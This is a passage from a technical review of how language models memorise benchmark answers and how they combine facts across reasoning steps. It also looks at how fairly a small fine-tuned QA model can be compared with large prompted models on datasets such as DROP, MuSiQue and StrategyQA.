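| DROP | 652 | 41.7 | 45.5 | +9.0% | +0.5 to +7.0 |
| ROPES | 197 | 41.9 | 52.6 | +25.7% | +4.8 to +16.7 |
| DROP-CS | 110 | 38.5 | 42.2 | +9.6% | −3.6 to +10.9 |
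| NewsQA | 759 | 53.4 | 51.4 | −3.7% | −5.8 to +1.8 |
| PIQA | 588 | 60.3 | 60.4 | +0.1% | −4.8 to +4.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 129 | 60.7 | 61.0 | +0.4% | −10.2 to +10.8 |
| QASC | 99 | 36.4 | 33.7 | −7.4% | −9.9 to +4.5 |

Only the gains on DROP and ROPES are statistically significant. On ROPES, the gain is 10.7 points whether or not the memorisable questions are included. On DROP, it is 3.8 points on the filtered questions and 6.3 on all questions without numeric answers. Memorisation may explain some of the DROP gain, or the extra data may help less with the kind of question that passes the filters. Much of the gain remains when memorisation is unlikely, unlike BART's performance on factual questions without a text.

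This is good evidence, but its scope is limited. The experiment leaves out all questions with numeric answers, which make up most of DROP, so it can't show whether the model calculates numbers or remembers them. Some subsets are also small. The interval for CommonsenseQA runs from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 11, so the lack of a significant change there is weak evidence that nothing changed. The experiment also used different models from Base and Base+RATD, which were trained on far more tasks.

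The filters don't cover BART's original pretraining text, which could have contained relevant passages. Both models share that pretraining, so it alone can't explain the difference between them. But the extra training might have made it easier to use information BART had already stored.

The experiment also doesn't show what the second model learned. Hartill and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the generated data taught it useful ways of reasoning about quantities. But part of the gain may come from learning to reply with one of the options named in the question. Many ROPES questions name two options, one of which is the answer, and some of the generated questions have a similar pattern.

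A further problem is that training on close matches to some questions in a benchmark can improve scores on its other questions. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on rewritten versions of half of MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories. Accuracy on the other half rose from 66 per cent to between 86 and 88. Training on texts that were merely similar to the puzzles made almost no difference. When the rewritten puzzles were about as common as natural duplicates are in real training data, three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters still gained 10 to 11 points on the other half.

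Checking test questions one at a time does not rule out a gain that comes from training on text similar to the test in subject and style. The gain on DROP could have this cause, because GenBERT's stories imitate DROP in both. The gain on ROPES was larger and is less likely to come from similarity, since the stories were not modelled on ROPES.

### When a memorised answer lowers the score

Memorising can also make results worse. Hartill and colleagues found that, with gold context, Base scored 60.8 on MuSiQue but Base+RATD scored only 43.8. Base+RATD also scored lower than Base with retrieved text, though by much less. MuSiQue is the only one of the six test datasets whose training questions they also used to build RATD examples.

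The model may have been giving answers it had learned from similar training questions. When asked "Who is the spouse of the Green performer?", it answered "anna gordy gaye", which is the answer to several training questions beginning "Who is the spouse of". The model scored zero on 1,670 development questions, and for 716 of these (43 per cent) its answer exactly matched the answer to some MuSiQue training question.

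Those 1,670 answers must come from the test with retrieved text. The development set has 2,417 questions, and if 1,670 of them scored zero, the average could not exceed 31, well below the gold-context score of 43.8. The count is an upper limit on memorised errors, because a wrong answer can match a training answer by chance. Hartill and colleagues do not report the same count for Base, which would show how often that happens.

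MuSiQue's training set makes this kind of memorising easy. It has 19,938 questions but only 2,057 distinct answers, so each answer occurs almost ten times on average, usually with questions of similar form. RATD probably made memorising more likely, because when the retrieved text lacks the evidence, a model can still reduce its training error by linking the form of the question to a frequent answer. Base also trained on MuSiQue questions, but its contexts either contained the evidence or came with "no answer" as the correct output.

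Hartill and colleagues tried two repairs, each of which required training a new model:

- **Leaving out the MuSiQue RATD examples** raised the gold-context score to 62.4, slightly above Base.
- **Keeping the examples but filtering them so that every answer was unique** raised the score by 10.6 points with gold context and 3.0 with retrieved text.

Neither repair noticeably affected the other datasets. Hartill and colleagues conclude that RATD is sound as long as developers check the training questions for such biases. The first repair strongly supports their explanation of the failure. The second brings the gold-context score only to about 54.4, still more than six points below Base, so repeated answers don't seem to account for the whole loss.

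The similarity formula would miss many of these errors. If two questions have a cosine similarity of 0.9 but their answers have one of 0.2, the similarity score is 55, so the test question counts as unlikely to be memorisable. This is correct if the concern is inflated test results, because the remembered answer would be wrong. But the filtered subsets can still contain questions that the model gets wrong because it remembers a training answer. Hartill and colleagues mention this as one possible reason for the small declines on NewsQA and QASC.

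Larger models make similar mistakes. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tests 11 language models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants that look much the same but have different answers. The best models solved nearly all the originals but did much worse on the variants, often because they gave the well-known solution to the original puzzle.

A model that gives a memorised wrong answer may still be able to reason. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained small models on four-digit addition and on questions that link two relationships, deliberately including some wrong answers in the training data. The models memorised the wrong answers but still solved new problems correctly. Even when a model gave a memorised wrong answer, it still carried out the internal process that it used for new problems.

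### Altered and newly written questions

Hartill and colleagues could search their own training mixture, but few developers publish the full pretraining data of newer models, so researchers often change the test instead. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains how two kinds of change can help reveal memorisation. If an edit changes the correct answer, a model that relies on memory will tend to give the old one. If an edit changes only the wording, a model that reasons should still answer correctly, while one that relies on memory may fail.

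One MuSiQue question is which currency is used where Billy Giles died. If the question is reworded to ask what money people spend there, the answer should still be "pound sterling". If the supplied text is changed so that he died in Dublin, the answer should become "euro", and a model that still gives "pound sterling" is not using the text.

*LastingBench* (2025) applies both kinds of change to HotpotQA. When the researchers reworded the questions, the share that Qwen3-8B answered exactly right fell from 83 to 50 per cent. Llama 4 Maverick, a much larger model, stayed at 67 per cent, so the new wording did not make the questions harder for every model. When they altered the questions to contradict the originals, Qwen3-8B still gave the original answer 19 per cent of the time.

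*MemoReason* (2026) replaces real names and details in documents with fictitious ones. All nine models tested did significantly worse when the replacements changed the correct answer, but only three did when the replacements left it unchanged. Unfamiliar names alone therefore can't explain most of the decline. The models seem to have relied partly on what they already knew, even with a document to read.

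With very small models, other weaknesses can look like memorisation. In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) replaced the correct option in multiple-choice exams with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct choice. Averaged over the models, accuracy fell by 57 per cent on a widely used public exam. A 2-billion-parameter model's score fell from 32 per cent to 3, far below the roughly 25 per cent expected from guessing. Its score also fell from 40 per cent to 3 on an exam that had never been public. The model can't have memorised that exam, so it was probably avoiding an option that is rarely correct.

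Changing the numbers in a question can also make it harder. GSM-Symbolic consists of 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, each with 50 variants that have new names and numbers. The paper introducing it reported that 25 models did worse on the variants and took this as a sign that the models weren't really reasoning. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, which was enough to explain four of those eight cases.

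Two of the smallest models seemed to decline for different reasons. Phi-2's decline disappeared when it wrote a program to do the calculation, which suggests that its arithmetic was weak. Gemma-2b's disappeared when it first listed the quantities in the problem, so it may have had trouble keeping track of them. Neither result suggests that the model had simply memorised the original problems.

A more direct test for memorised wording is to show a model only the beginning of a question and check whether it can reproduce the rest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each problem in MATH-500, a public mathematics test. The model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6 per cent of the incomplete problems. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. Qwen completed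 none of the problems in a test released after the model. This is strong evidence of memorisation, but the method would miss a model that had learned from paraphrases.

A model can't have seen newly generated questions, so it can't have memorised their answers. Wu and colleagues wrote a program that builds arithmetic expressions from random numbers, and the Qwen models became steadily less accurate as the expressions grew longer. They also used the expressions to check an odd result, that Qwen's scores on MATH-500 improved even when its training rewarded answers at random. Only correct rewards reliably improved its scores on the new expressions.

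Generating multi-hop questions is harder because the facts have to fit together. In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) built two matching collections of documents, one about real people and places and one with invented names. For example, Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent. Related names change together, so if Toronto becomes Metrovale, the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. The 1,200 questions require the same steps in both versions.

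Without documents, the models had an F1 of about 20 on the real version and close to 0 on the invented one. When the researchers supplied all the necessary documents and some distractors, the models did about as well on the invented version as on the real one, and sometimes better, so familiar names gave no advantage once the evidence was available. The smallest model of known size had 20 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for a model like Base. But Cohen and colleagues' placeholder-trained models, with at most 3 billion parameters, could also use facts they couldn't recall when a text supplied them.

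## Why a model that knows both facts may fail to combine them

A model may correctly state that Billy Giles died in Belfast and that Belfast is in Northern Ireland, but give the wrong answer when asked which country he died in. Experiments on small models suggest that this happens partly because training on single facts does not always store them in the part of the network where they are needed to answer a two-step question.

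### Measuring the gap

Press and colleagues named this failure the compositionality gap in 2022. It is the share of two-step questions that a model gets wrong, counting only those for which it answers both single steps correctly:

gap = both steps right but two-step question wrong ÷ both steps right

Suppose a model is asked 1,000 two-step questions and answers both single steps correctly for 500 of them. It gets 300 of those 500 two-step questions right and 200 wrong, so the gap is 200 ÷ 500, or 40 per cent. The other 500 questions are left out because a missing fact could explain a failure. If the model gets 50 of them right, its overall accuracy is 35 per cent, but we can't tell from that figure why it failed on the rest.

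The measure can exaggerate the problem. *Composition Collapse* (2026) points out that one correct answer doesn't prove that a model knows a fact reliably. If a model recalls each of two facts in only 80 per cent of wordings, it will recall both 64 per cent of the time. Even if it combined them perfectly, the measure would show a gap of 36 per cent.

Press and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family and found that the gap persisted up to the largest model, with 175 billion parameters. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) tested newer models on four kinds of question, such as the birth year of a book's author, and found that size helps up to a point. In the Llama 3 family, the gap fell from 72 per cent at 1 billion parameters to 39 at 405 billion, with no improvement beyond 70 billion. In the OLMo 2 family, it fell from 74 per cent at 1 billion to 49 at 32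 billion.

The two studies are not directly comparable because Press and colleagues asked full questions, while Khandelwal and Pavlick gave the model ten pairs of inputs and outputs, such as "Heartbreak Hotel" and 1935 (the birth year of its singer, Elvis Presley), from which it had to infer the relation. Still, the models closest in size to Hartill's failed on nearly three quarters of the questions whose parts they could answer.

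### Two routes to a right answer

When a model answers correctly without writing out any steps, it may have found the intermediate fact internally, which researchers call latent composition. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for this in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using the logit lens, which converts the vectors inside the network into words as if they were its final output.

When the model had to give the Spanish for the opposite of "bogus", the logit lens typically detected "authentic" in the middle layers before "auténtico" appeared. When the model had to give the birth year of a film's director, the logit lens did not detect the director's name. The model apparently went directly from the film to the year, though the logit lens can miss information that the network stores in another form.

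The model took the direct route more often on tasks where adding roughly the same vector to every input gives the right answer. The route it took was only weakly related to its accuracy, so a correct answer is weak evidence that a model worked through the steps, even when it demonstrably knows both facts.

### An eight-layer model and 40,000 invented facts

Outsiders cannot check whether a commercial model's training text already contained the combined fact. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training an eight-layer Transformer from scratch on invented facts. They created 2,000 entities and gave each one 20 relations to other entities, for a total of 40,000 facts.

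The examples here use real names to make the set-up easier to follow, but the model saw only arbitrary symbols. A single fact has the form "Belfast, country", with the answer "Northern Ireland". A two-step question has the form "Giles, place of death, country". The model has to answer "Northern Ireland" immediately, without first writing "Belfast".

Training included all 40,000 single facts and 273,600 two-step questions. The two-step questions used only 95 per cent of the facts, which can be called practised facts. The model learned the remaining 2,000 on their own and never saw them in a two-step question, so these are isolated facts. Zhang and colleagues then tested the model on new combinations of four kinds:

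| Test | First fact | Second fact | Standard model (%) | Looped model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-II | practised | practised | 100 | 100 |
| Test-OI | isolated | practised | over 80 | 97 |
| Test-IO | practised | isolated | near 0 | 97 |
| Test-OO | isolated | isolated | near 0 | 84 |

The standard model could recall isolated facts when asked about them directly and could use them as the first step, but not as the second.

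Even the successes took a lot of training. The model memorised its two-step training questions early, learned to answer new ones much later, and learned to answer questions with an isolated first fact later still. The reported settings imply that it went through its training data about 46,000 times.

### Why the second fact is the obstacle

A Transformer passes its input through its layers once, from lowest to highest. Zhang and colleagues used the logit lens and found that the intermediate answer ("Belfast") had formed by layer 5. The final answer began to emerge in layer 6, so the second look-up takes place in layers 6 to 8.

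When the model is asked only which country Belfast is in, the lower layers look up the answer, and "Northern Ireland" has formed by layer 5. The upper layers only turn it into output. Training on single facts therefore teaches the lower layers that Belfast is in Northern Ireland, but a two-step question needs that fact in the upper layers, which learn it only from two-step questions.

Zhang and colleagues tested this account in several ways. In the patching experiment, they replaced the vector for "Belfast" in the Giles question at layer 5 with one the model had produced for a different fact with the same answer, such as the birthplace of C. S. Lewis. If the model still answers correctly, it must represent Belfast in much the same way whichever fact led to it.

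Early in training, the swap usually failed. Swaps from practised facts began to work at about the time the model learned to answer new two-step questions. Swaps from isolated facts began to work later, as the model learned to use an isolated fact as the first step. This explains why the first fact need not be practised. Any first fact whose answer is Belfast produces the same internal "Belfast", which the upper layers can already use.

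The researchers used linear probes to test how well a single matrix multiplication could predict the network's final vector from an earlier one. For single facts, the prediction was almost perfect from layer 5 onwards, so the upper layers did little more than convert a finished answer. For two-step questions, the prediction from layer 5 was much worse, which suggests that the upper layers still performed substantial computation.

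A probe shows only a statistical relationship, but the researchers got the same result when they blocked information inside the network. Accuracy fell almost to zero when they stopped layers 6 to 8 from attending to the intermediate answer in a two-step question, but hardly changed when they stopped the same layers from attending to the entity in a single fact.

In the most direct test, Zhang and colleagues taught the upper layers the missing facts. They fed the internal vectors for an entity and a relation straight into layer 6 and trained the layers above to give the right answer. This extra training used the isolated facts but no two-step questions made from them, and accuracy rose substantially on both tests the model had been failing.

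Ordinary pretrained models show signs of the same problem. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) describes an experiment in which Biran and colleagues (2024) copied vectors from later layers into earlier ones. The models then correctly answered up to 66 per cent of the two-step questions they had got wrong. They evidently contained the facts but had computed the intermediate answer too late to use them.

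### Running the same layers twice

If the upper layers lack facts that the lower layers have, one remedy is to share parameters between them. Zhang and colleagues built a looped model in which layers 5 to 8 have the same parameters as layers 1 to 4. The input passes through the same four layers twice, so a fact stored in those layers is available in both passes.

Looping the model's layers raised accuracy on questions with an isolated second fact from almost nothing to 97 per cent. Extra capacity can't explain the gain, because the looped model has only half as many separate layers to train as the standard model. The looped model's vector for the intermediate answer also came to resemble the one it formed when it read that entity's name as input, with a cosine similarity of 0.81, compared with about 0 in the standard model.

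The size of the improvement is uncertain, because the table gives 84 per cent for questions with two isolated facts but an appendix gives about 60. A Llama-style looped model scored 54 per cent on the same test. On real facts from Wikidata, a public database, the GPT-style looped model scored 66 per cent when both facts were isolated and 79 per cent when only the second was isolated. Depth also mattered, as a looped model with only four layers scored about 10 per cent with two isolated facts.

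Looping may also help with longer chains. Venuto and Venuto report that Kohli and colleagues (2026) ran the loop more times, which let looped models reason over more steps than they had seen in training.

Venuto and Venuto kept the standard design and changed the training data. They showed the model each individual fact a second time with a placeholder in front, so that the fact appeared where the second step of a two-step question would be. In a small world of 200 entities and 20 relations, this raised accuracy on pairs of isolated facts from near zero to 100 per cent.

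The recipe failed when only the isolated facts appeared in the new position, and failed completely when the researchers removed the two-step questions from training. They suggest that practised facts must appear in both forms to link the new format to the skill of combining facts. With ten times as many entities and relations, the model improved but did not reach full accuracy in the time allowed.

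### People who never appear in a combined fact

The facts in these experiments are strings of symbols. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same failure occurs with ordinary sentences. They invented 100,000 people, each with one friend, one enemy and details such as a birthday, a home town and a university. They divided these people into two groups of 50,000, keeping each person in the same group as their friend and enemy.

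Researchers trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model on several differently worded biographies of each person. The training data also included text that combined two facts for the exposed group, but only single facts for the held-out group. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on questions about three quarters of the exposed group and tested it on the remaining quarter and the held-out group.

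They compared nine kinds of additional text. Some sentences left out the linking name, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford". Others included it, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford". They also wrote both versions as structured entries, like database rows. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the nine kinds.

| Text added to pretraining | Exposed, one step | Exposed, two steps | Held-out, one step | Held-out, two steps |
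|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 1 | 97 | 1 |
| Sentences with the linking name | 96 | 2 | 89 | 2 |
| Sentences without it | 83 | 54 | 75 | 1 |
| Both kinds of sentence | 89 | 68 | 79 | 1 |
| Structured entries without the name | 96 | 71 | 40 | 1 |
| Both versions, as sentences and entries | 99 | 76 | 82 | 1 |

Two-step accuracy for the held-out group never rose above chance. Even when the model answered both single steps correctly, it failed on every two-step question about these people, a compositionality gap of 100 per cent. For the exposed group, the smallest gap was 40 per cent. Three-step accuracy stayed at 1 or 2 per cent for both groups, whatever text the researchers added.

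Sentences that included the linking name did not help on their own, probably because a model given "Delia Crane was born in" can predict "Ashford" from the fact about Crane alone, without connecting Halloway with Ashford. When the name is missing, the model has to make that connection.

The improvement for exposed people may come from recalling answers rather than combining facts. Karmim and colleagues kept the test questions out of fine-tuning, but the added pretraining text may have contained the answers. A model trained on the statement that Halloway's friend was born in Ashford can store this as one more fact about Halloway. The researchers conclude that the model learned associations tied to particular people, not a reusable method of combining facts.

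Model size made no difference in the range that includes Hartill's models. With no combined text in pretraining, GPT-2 models with 124, 354 and 774 million parameters all scored 1 per cent on two-step questions about held-out people. Karmim and colleagues argue that exposure to combined facts is necessary for latent composition. Their results support this for standard models trained in the usual way, but the looped models and the repositioned facts show that models can achieve it in other ways.

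### Longer chains need far more examples

When a model is trained on combinations of facts, the amount of training it needs grows quickly with the length of the chain. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model on invented people linked by 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "advisor". The training data contained all the individual facts, and the test questions combined them in new ways.

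| Steps | Training questions needed | Possible questions | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 200,000 | 800,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 2,000,000 | 16,000,000 | 12.5% |

With these amounts, the model answered at least 94 per cent of the new questions correctly. The researchers started with the two-step amount, so fewer questions might have been enough. With half as many four-step questions, accuracy was only 6 per cent. Questions with more steps need more training examples mainly because there are more possible relation sequences. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation at each of the first two steps, the model learned four-step questions from the 20,000 examples that had been enough for two steps.

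Larger GPT-2 models, with up to 774 million parameters, needed just as many examples. Training order mattered much more than size. When the model learned two-step questions first, then three-step ones and finally four-step ones, it needed 100,000 four-step questions instead of 2 million, or 232,000 examples including the easier questions. Mixing in the same easier questions from the beginning helped only a little.

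The model found each intermediate answer in a higher layer than the one before, so longer chains also need deeper networks. On a smaller dataset, a two-layer model answered 31 per cent of two-step questions correctly, and a three-layer model answered 96 per cent. On four-step questions, a four-layer model scored 83 per cent and a five-layer model scored 95 per cent.

Yao and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the number of layers L needed for k steps in the worst case:

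L ≥ k ÷ (8 × p × d × H)

Here p is the number of bits the network uses for each value, d is the width of its vectors and H is the number of attention heads per layer. The bound is of little use for models of practical size. For a GPT-2 model with 16-bit values, vectors of 768 numbers and 12 heads, the divisor is about 1.2 million, so the formula wouldn't require a second layer until the chain had more than a million steps. The measured accuracies are much better evidence that depth matters.

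### Writing down the intermediate answer

All these difficulties arise when the model has to answer without writing out the intermediate step. If it first writes "Belfast", the word becomes part of its input and passes through the lower layers, where the model has stored which country Belfast is in. Writing the step down therefore has much the same effect as a loop. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Xinhao Yao and colleagues (2025) that used the same kind of invented facts. In that study, training a model to write out the intermediate step raised its accuracy with two isolated facts to nearly 100 per cent. The looped model scored lower, but its training examples didn't have to include the intermediate step.

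In larger models, writing out steps reduces the gap but doesn't always close it. Khandelwal and Pavlick compared reasoning models, which write at length before answering, with ordinary models of the same generation. The gap was 18 per cent for OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini and 49 per cent for GPT-4o, and 31 per cent for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and 41 per cent for DeepSeek-V3. The models in each pair differ in other ways too, so written reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

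Even with no special training, language models sometimes combine facts without writing out the intermediate steps. *Composition Collapse* cites work by Yang and colleagues (2025) showing that success varies greatly with the type of entity involved, even when a model knows each fact.

### When the text supplies the facts

Hartill's models usually read the facts in a context, so only some of these findings apply to them. The explanation based on where facts are stored doesn't apply directly, because a fact in the context is part of the input and any layer can in principle access it. These models should still need to take the steps in order, because a model can't look up Belfast's country before it has identified Belfast.

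Karmim and colleagues cite earlier research as showing that the failure does not occur when the facts are in the context. But Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that models sometimes fail even then. The test gave three people's birth years and then linked other people to those three, for example by stating that Bob was born in the same year as Ann. The model had to complete a sentence with Bob's birth year.

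Guessing among the three years gives 33 per cent accuracy. Models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters did not reliably do better, even after training on a trillion tokens of text. The best, Transformers with 8 billion parameters, reached about 50 per cent, but most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the context included 500 tokens of unrelated text. None of these models had been trained to answer questions. Base had been trained on many questions that require combining facts from a context, and its F1 of 60.8 on MuSiQue with gold paragraphs suggests that such training helps. But MuSiQue was only partially unseen, and F1 is not comparable with Allen-Zhu's accuracy scores.

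For larger models that can already answer questions, reading errors seem to be more common than failures to combine. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) asked a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model questions and gave it the two documents needed to answer each one. When everything was in English, the model had answered both sub-questions correctly in 14 per cent of the cases where it got the whole question wrong, and had got at least one sub-question wrong in the rest.

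This percentage is a share of all wrong answers, so it is not a compositionality gap. In the invented example at the start, the model got 650 questions wrong and knew both facts for 200 of them, so this percentage would be 31 per cent, while the compositionality gap is 40 per cent.

Meng and colleagues also tried to fix the failures, using documents and questions in five languages. Telling the model to think step by step helped somewhat. Giving it the sub-questions one at a time, then showing it its own answers, raised F1 on the failed questions from 7.2 to 39.8. That is still low, given that the second sub-question has the same answer as the whole question. Some of these failures probably come from the wording or language of the answer rather than from reasoning.

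### Combined facts in the training mixture

Training a standard model on more single facts is unlikely to teach it to combine the facts stored in its parameters. It would need to practise using a large share of its facts as the second step of a question, which is impractical for general knowledge. Zhang and colleagues used 7.2 two-step questions per practised fact, but they had to select an unusually dense part of Wikidata to get that many. They report that the facts behind 2WikiMultiHopQA provide only about 0.5. This is another reason to give a small model a text instead of relying on what it remembers.

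Combined examples are more promising when each comes with its own context. Because the facts change from one example to the next, the model can do well only by learning a procedure that works on any text. Allen-Zhu recommends including simple two-step examples early in pretraining instead of leaving them until later, but did not train a model this way. Yao and colleagues' results also favour starting with short chains, though their model recalled facts from memory instead of reading them in a context. The Auckland training follows a similar order, with fact-linking exercises in Stage 1 and most of the multi-hop questions in Stage 2. Hartill and colleagues' ablations removed only numerical data, so it is unknown how much these exercises and questions contributed.

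The choice of answers also matters, because a model can learn that a certain form of question usually has a certain answer. To guard against this in their Wikidata questions, Zhang and colleagues required at least ten different answers for each pair of relations and allowed no answer to make up more than a fifth of the examples. A similar limit might have prevented some of the memorised answers that Base+RATD gave on MuSiQue.

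## Comparing the small model with large prompted models

Hartill and colleagues conclude that a small model can match or beat much larger models that have not been fine-tuned, citing results on DROP and on StrategyQA with retrieved text. On StrategyQA, Base+RATD scored 58.9 per cent and the 175-billion-parameter OPT scored 58.5. These scores measure different abilities, because Base+RATD read text from Wikipedia, while OPT saw five worked examples and had to supply every fact from memory.

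### What a fair comparison has to hold equal

How researchers prompt a large model can change its score as much as which model they choose. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reports results for a single 540-billion-parameter model on DROP questions with numeric answers. The paper doesn't name the model, but Google's PaLM is the same size.

| What the model received with the passage and question | Correct (%) |
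|---|---|
| Nothing else | 47 |
| Worked examples that give only the answer | 58 |
| Worked examples with written reasoning | 65 |
| Worked examples that split the question into smaller ones | 76 |

These percentages combine the paper's separate results for football and other passages. The model's parameters stayed the same, so the prompt alone accounts for a 29-point difference.

Worked examples show a model what to do and what an answer should look like. Base and Base+RATD receive none at test time, but they have already trained on millions of questions with short answers like those in the test datasets, whereas GPT-3 was trained only to continue text. A zero-shot test therefore favours the Auckland models. Giving GPT-3 a few examples makes the comparison fairer, though it still sees far fewer than the Auckland models did in training.

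Supplied evidence matters most when the questions depend on facts. Comparisons on DROP are fair here because every model reads the same passage. On StrategyQA and CommonsenseQA, the large prompted models had only the question, so a small model with retrieved text had an advantage. The fairest comparison gives both models the same text, as Hartill did when GR+RATD and StableVicuna answered from the same rationales.

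The Auckland models write only the answer, while a large model can write out its reasoning first, and can do so many times. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had models write 40 solutions to each question and took the most common final answer. Voting helps mainly when a model already tends to give the right answer. Suppose a model answers one yes/no question correctly in 28 of 40 attempts and another in 12 of 40. Voting gives the right answer to the first and the wrong answer to the second, so the expected score for the pair stays at one out of two. The score rises only if there are more questions of the first kind than of the second.

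The form of the answer also affects the score. A model that replies to a DROP question with a full sentence loses F1 even if the sentence contains the right number. *Least-to-Most* reduced this problem by starting the model's answer with the words "The answer is". The "Yes or no -" prefix had a similar effect for Base on StrategyQA.

The last condition is exposure to the test material. The large models' web training data may include some of the test questions, and the Auckland models trained on stories modelled on DROP. A model can also be exposed without anyone supplying answers. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) used PaLM to generate 32 solutions to each of several thousand DROP training questions. They kept the solutions that agreed with the majority answer, whether or not it was correct, and trained PaLM on them. With voting, its score on DROP's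 development questions rose from 78.2 to 83.0, but DROP no longer counts as unseen for that model under the Auckland definition.

### StrategyQA

The StrategyQA results from 2022 and 2023 show how differently researchers tested the models.

| Model | Conditions | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base+RATD, 440 million | Question only | 53.9 |
| Base+RATD, 440 million | Retrieved text | 58.9 |
| T0++, 11 billion | No worked examples | 54.4 |
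| UnifiedQA-v2, 11 billion | No worked examples | 57.9 |
| PaLM, 8 billion | Five worked examples | 55.4 |
| OPT, 175 billion | Five worked examples | 58.5 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | Five worked examples | 73.9 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | Worked examples with written reasoning | 75.3 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | The same, with voting over 40 solutions | 81.6 |

With 2,290 questions, each score near 58 per cent has a sampling error of about one point. Base+RATD's leads over OPT and UnifiedQA-v2 are therefore too small to distinguish from chance, but its lead over T0++ is probably real. Given only the question, Base+RATD scores about the same as T0++ and four points below UnifiedQA-v2. The retrieved text adds five points to its score, but we can't tell from these results how much the larger models would have gained from the same text.

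A tie between Base+RATD and OPT at 58 or 59 also means that both are only slightly better than guessing. *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (Tay, Wei and colleagues, 2022) includes StrategyQA among tasks on which PaLM either improved little between 8 and 62 billion parameters and then jumped at 540 billion, or remained close to chance even at that size. PaLM reached 73.9 on StrategyQA, so StrategyQA must be one of the tasks on which it jumped. Matching a prompted model from 2022 was therefore a low bar on this dataset unless the model was one of the very largest.

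With five examples and no written reasoning, PaLM 540B scored 15 points more than Base+RATD did with retrieved text. Writing out its reasoning once added only 2.5 points in Tay and colleagues' test, for a score of 76.4, and 1.4 points in Wang and colleagues' test. In the latter, voting among 40 written solutions added another 6.3 points and brought the score to 81.6. That score also took far more computation, because PaLM 540B has about 1,200 times as many parameters as Base+RATD and wrote 40 solutions to each question, while Base+RATD writes a single word.

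Training can matter as much as these prompting methods. Tay and colleagues trained PaLM 540B a little longer on the same text, this time to restore missing stretches. This took only 0.16 per cent more computation than PaLM's original training and raised its StrategyQA score with five plain examples from 73.9 to 78.3. The resulting model, U-PaLM, scored slightly lower, at 76.6, when it wrote out its reasoning. Minerva, a version of PaLM 540B with extra training on mathematical text, scored only 61.9 with written reasoning, about 15 points below U-PaLM.

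U-PaLM also reads its whole input in both directions before it answers, whereas the original PaLM reads only from left to right. Tay and colleagues think this helped on tasks that involve reading a text. The 8-billion-parameter U-PaLM beat the original 540-billion-parameter PaLM on two puzzles, following walking directions and recognising shapes from drawing commands. BART has always read its input in both directions and restored missing text, so part of the Auckland models' strength relative to GPT-3 may come from BART's design rather than from the 79 or 93 training tasks.

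### CommonsenseQA, and figures from another dataset

On CommonsenseQA, Base+RATD scored 64.0 per cent when given only the question. Hartill and colleagues compare this with GPT-3 scores of 81.5 without worked examples and 85.0 with them, but those are not CommonsenseQA scores. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports these figures as F1 scores, not accuracies, on CoQA, a dataset in which a model reads a passage and answers a series of questions about it. Its common-sense tests used three other datasets. Hartill repeated the comparison in the 2024 thesis.

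The PaLM figures in the same comparison are doubtful too. Hartill and colleagues list PaLM 540B at 69.2 without worked examples and 81.5 with them, and PaLM 8B at 66.0 and 77.6. The 77.6 is especially hard to believe because it would put an 8-billion-parameter model far above a 137-billion-parameter one that Wang and colleagues tested on the same dataset. The PaLM figures may well be CoQA scores too, and they need checking against Google's original tables before use.

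Wang and colleagues' results for models that saw worked examples with written reasoning are a better basis for comparison.

| Model | CommonsenseQA, one solution | CommonsenseQA, voting | StrategyQA, one solution | StrategyQA, voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2, 20 billion | 51.4 | 55.7 | 53.3 | 54.9 |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 57.9 | 63.1 | 65.4 | 67.8 |
| GPT-3, code-davinci-001 | 46.6 | 54.9 | 56.7 | 61.7 |
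| GPT-3, code-davinci-002 | 79.0 | 81.5 | 73.4 | 79.8 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 79.0 | 80.7 | 75.3 | 81.6 |

With these figures, the small model looks better than it does in Hartill and colleagues' own comparison. It scores 64.0, about the same as LaMDA with voting and nine points above the older GPT-3 version. It still trails PaLM 540B and the newer GPT-3 version by 15 points or more. The 11-billion-parameter UnifiedQA also beat it, scoring 76.2 without any worked examples.

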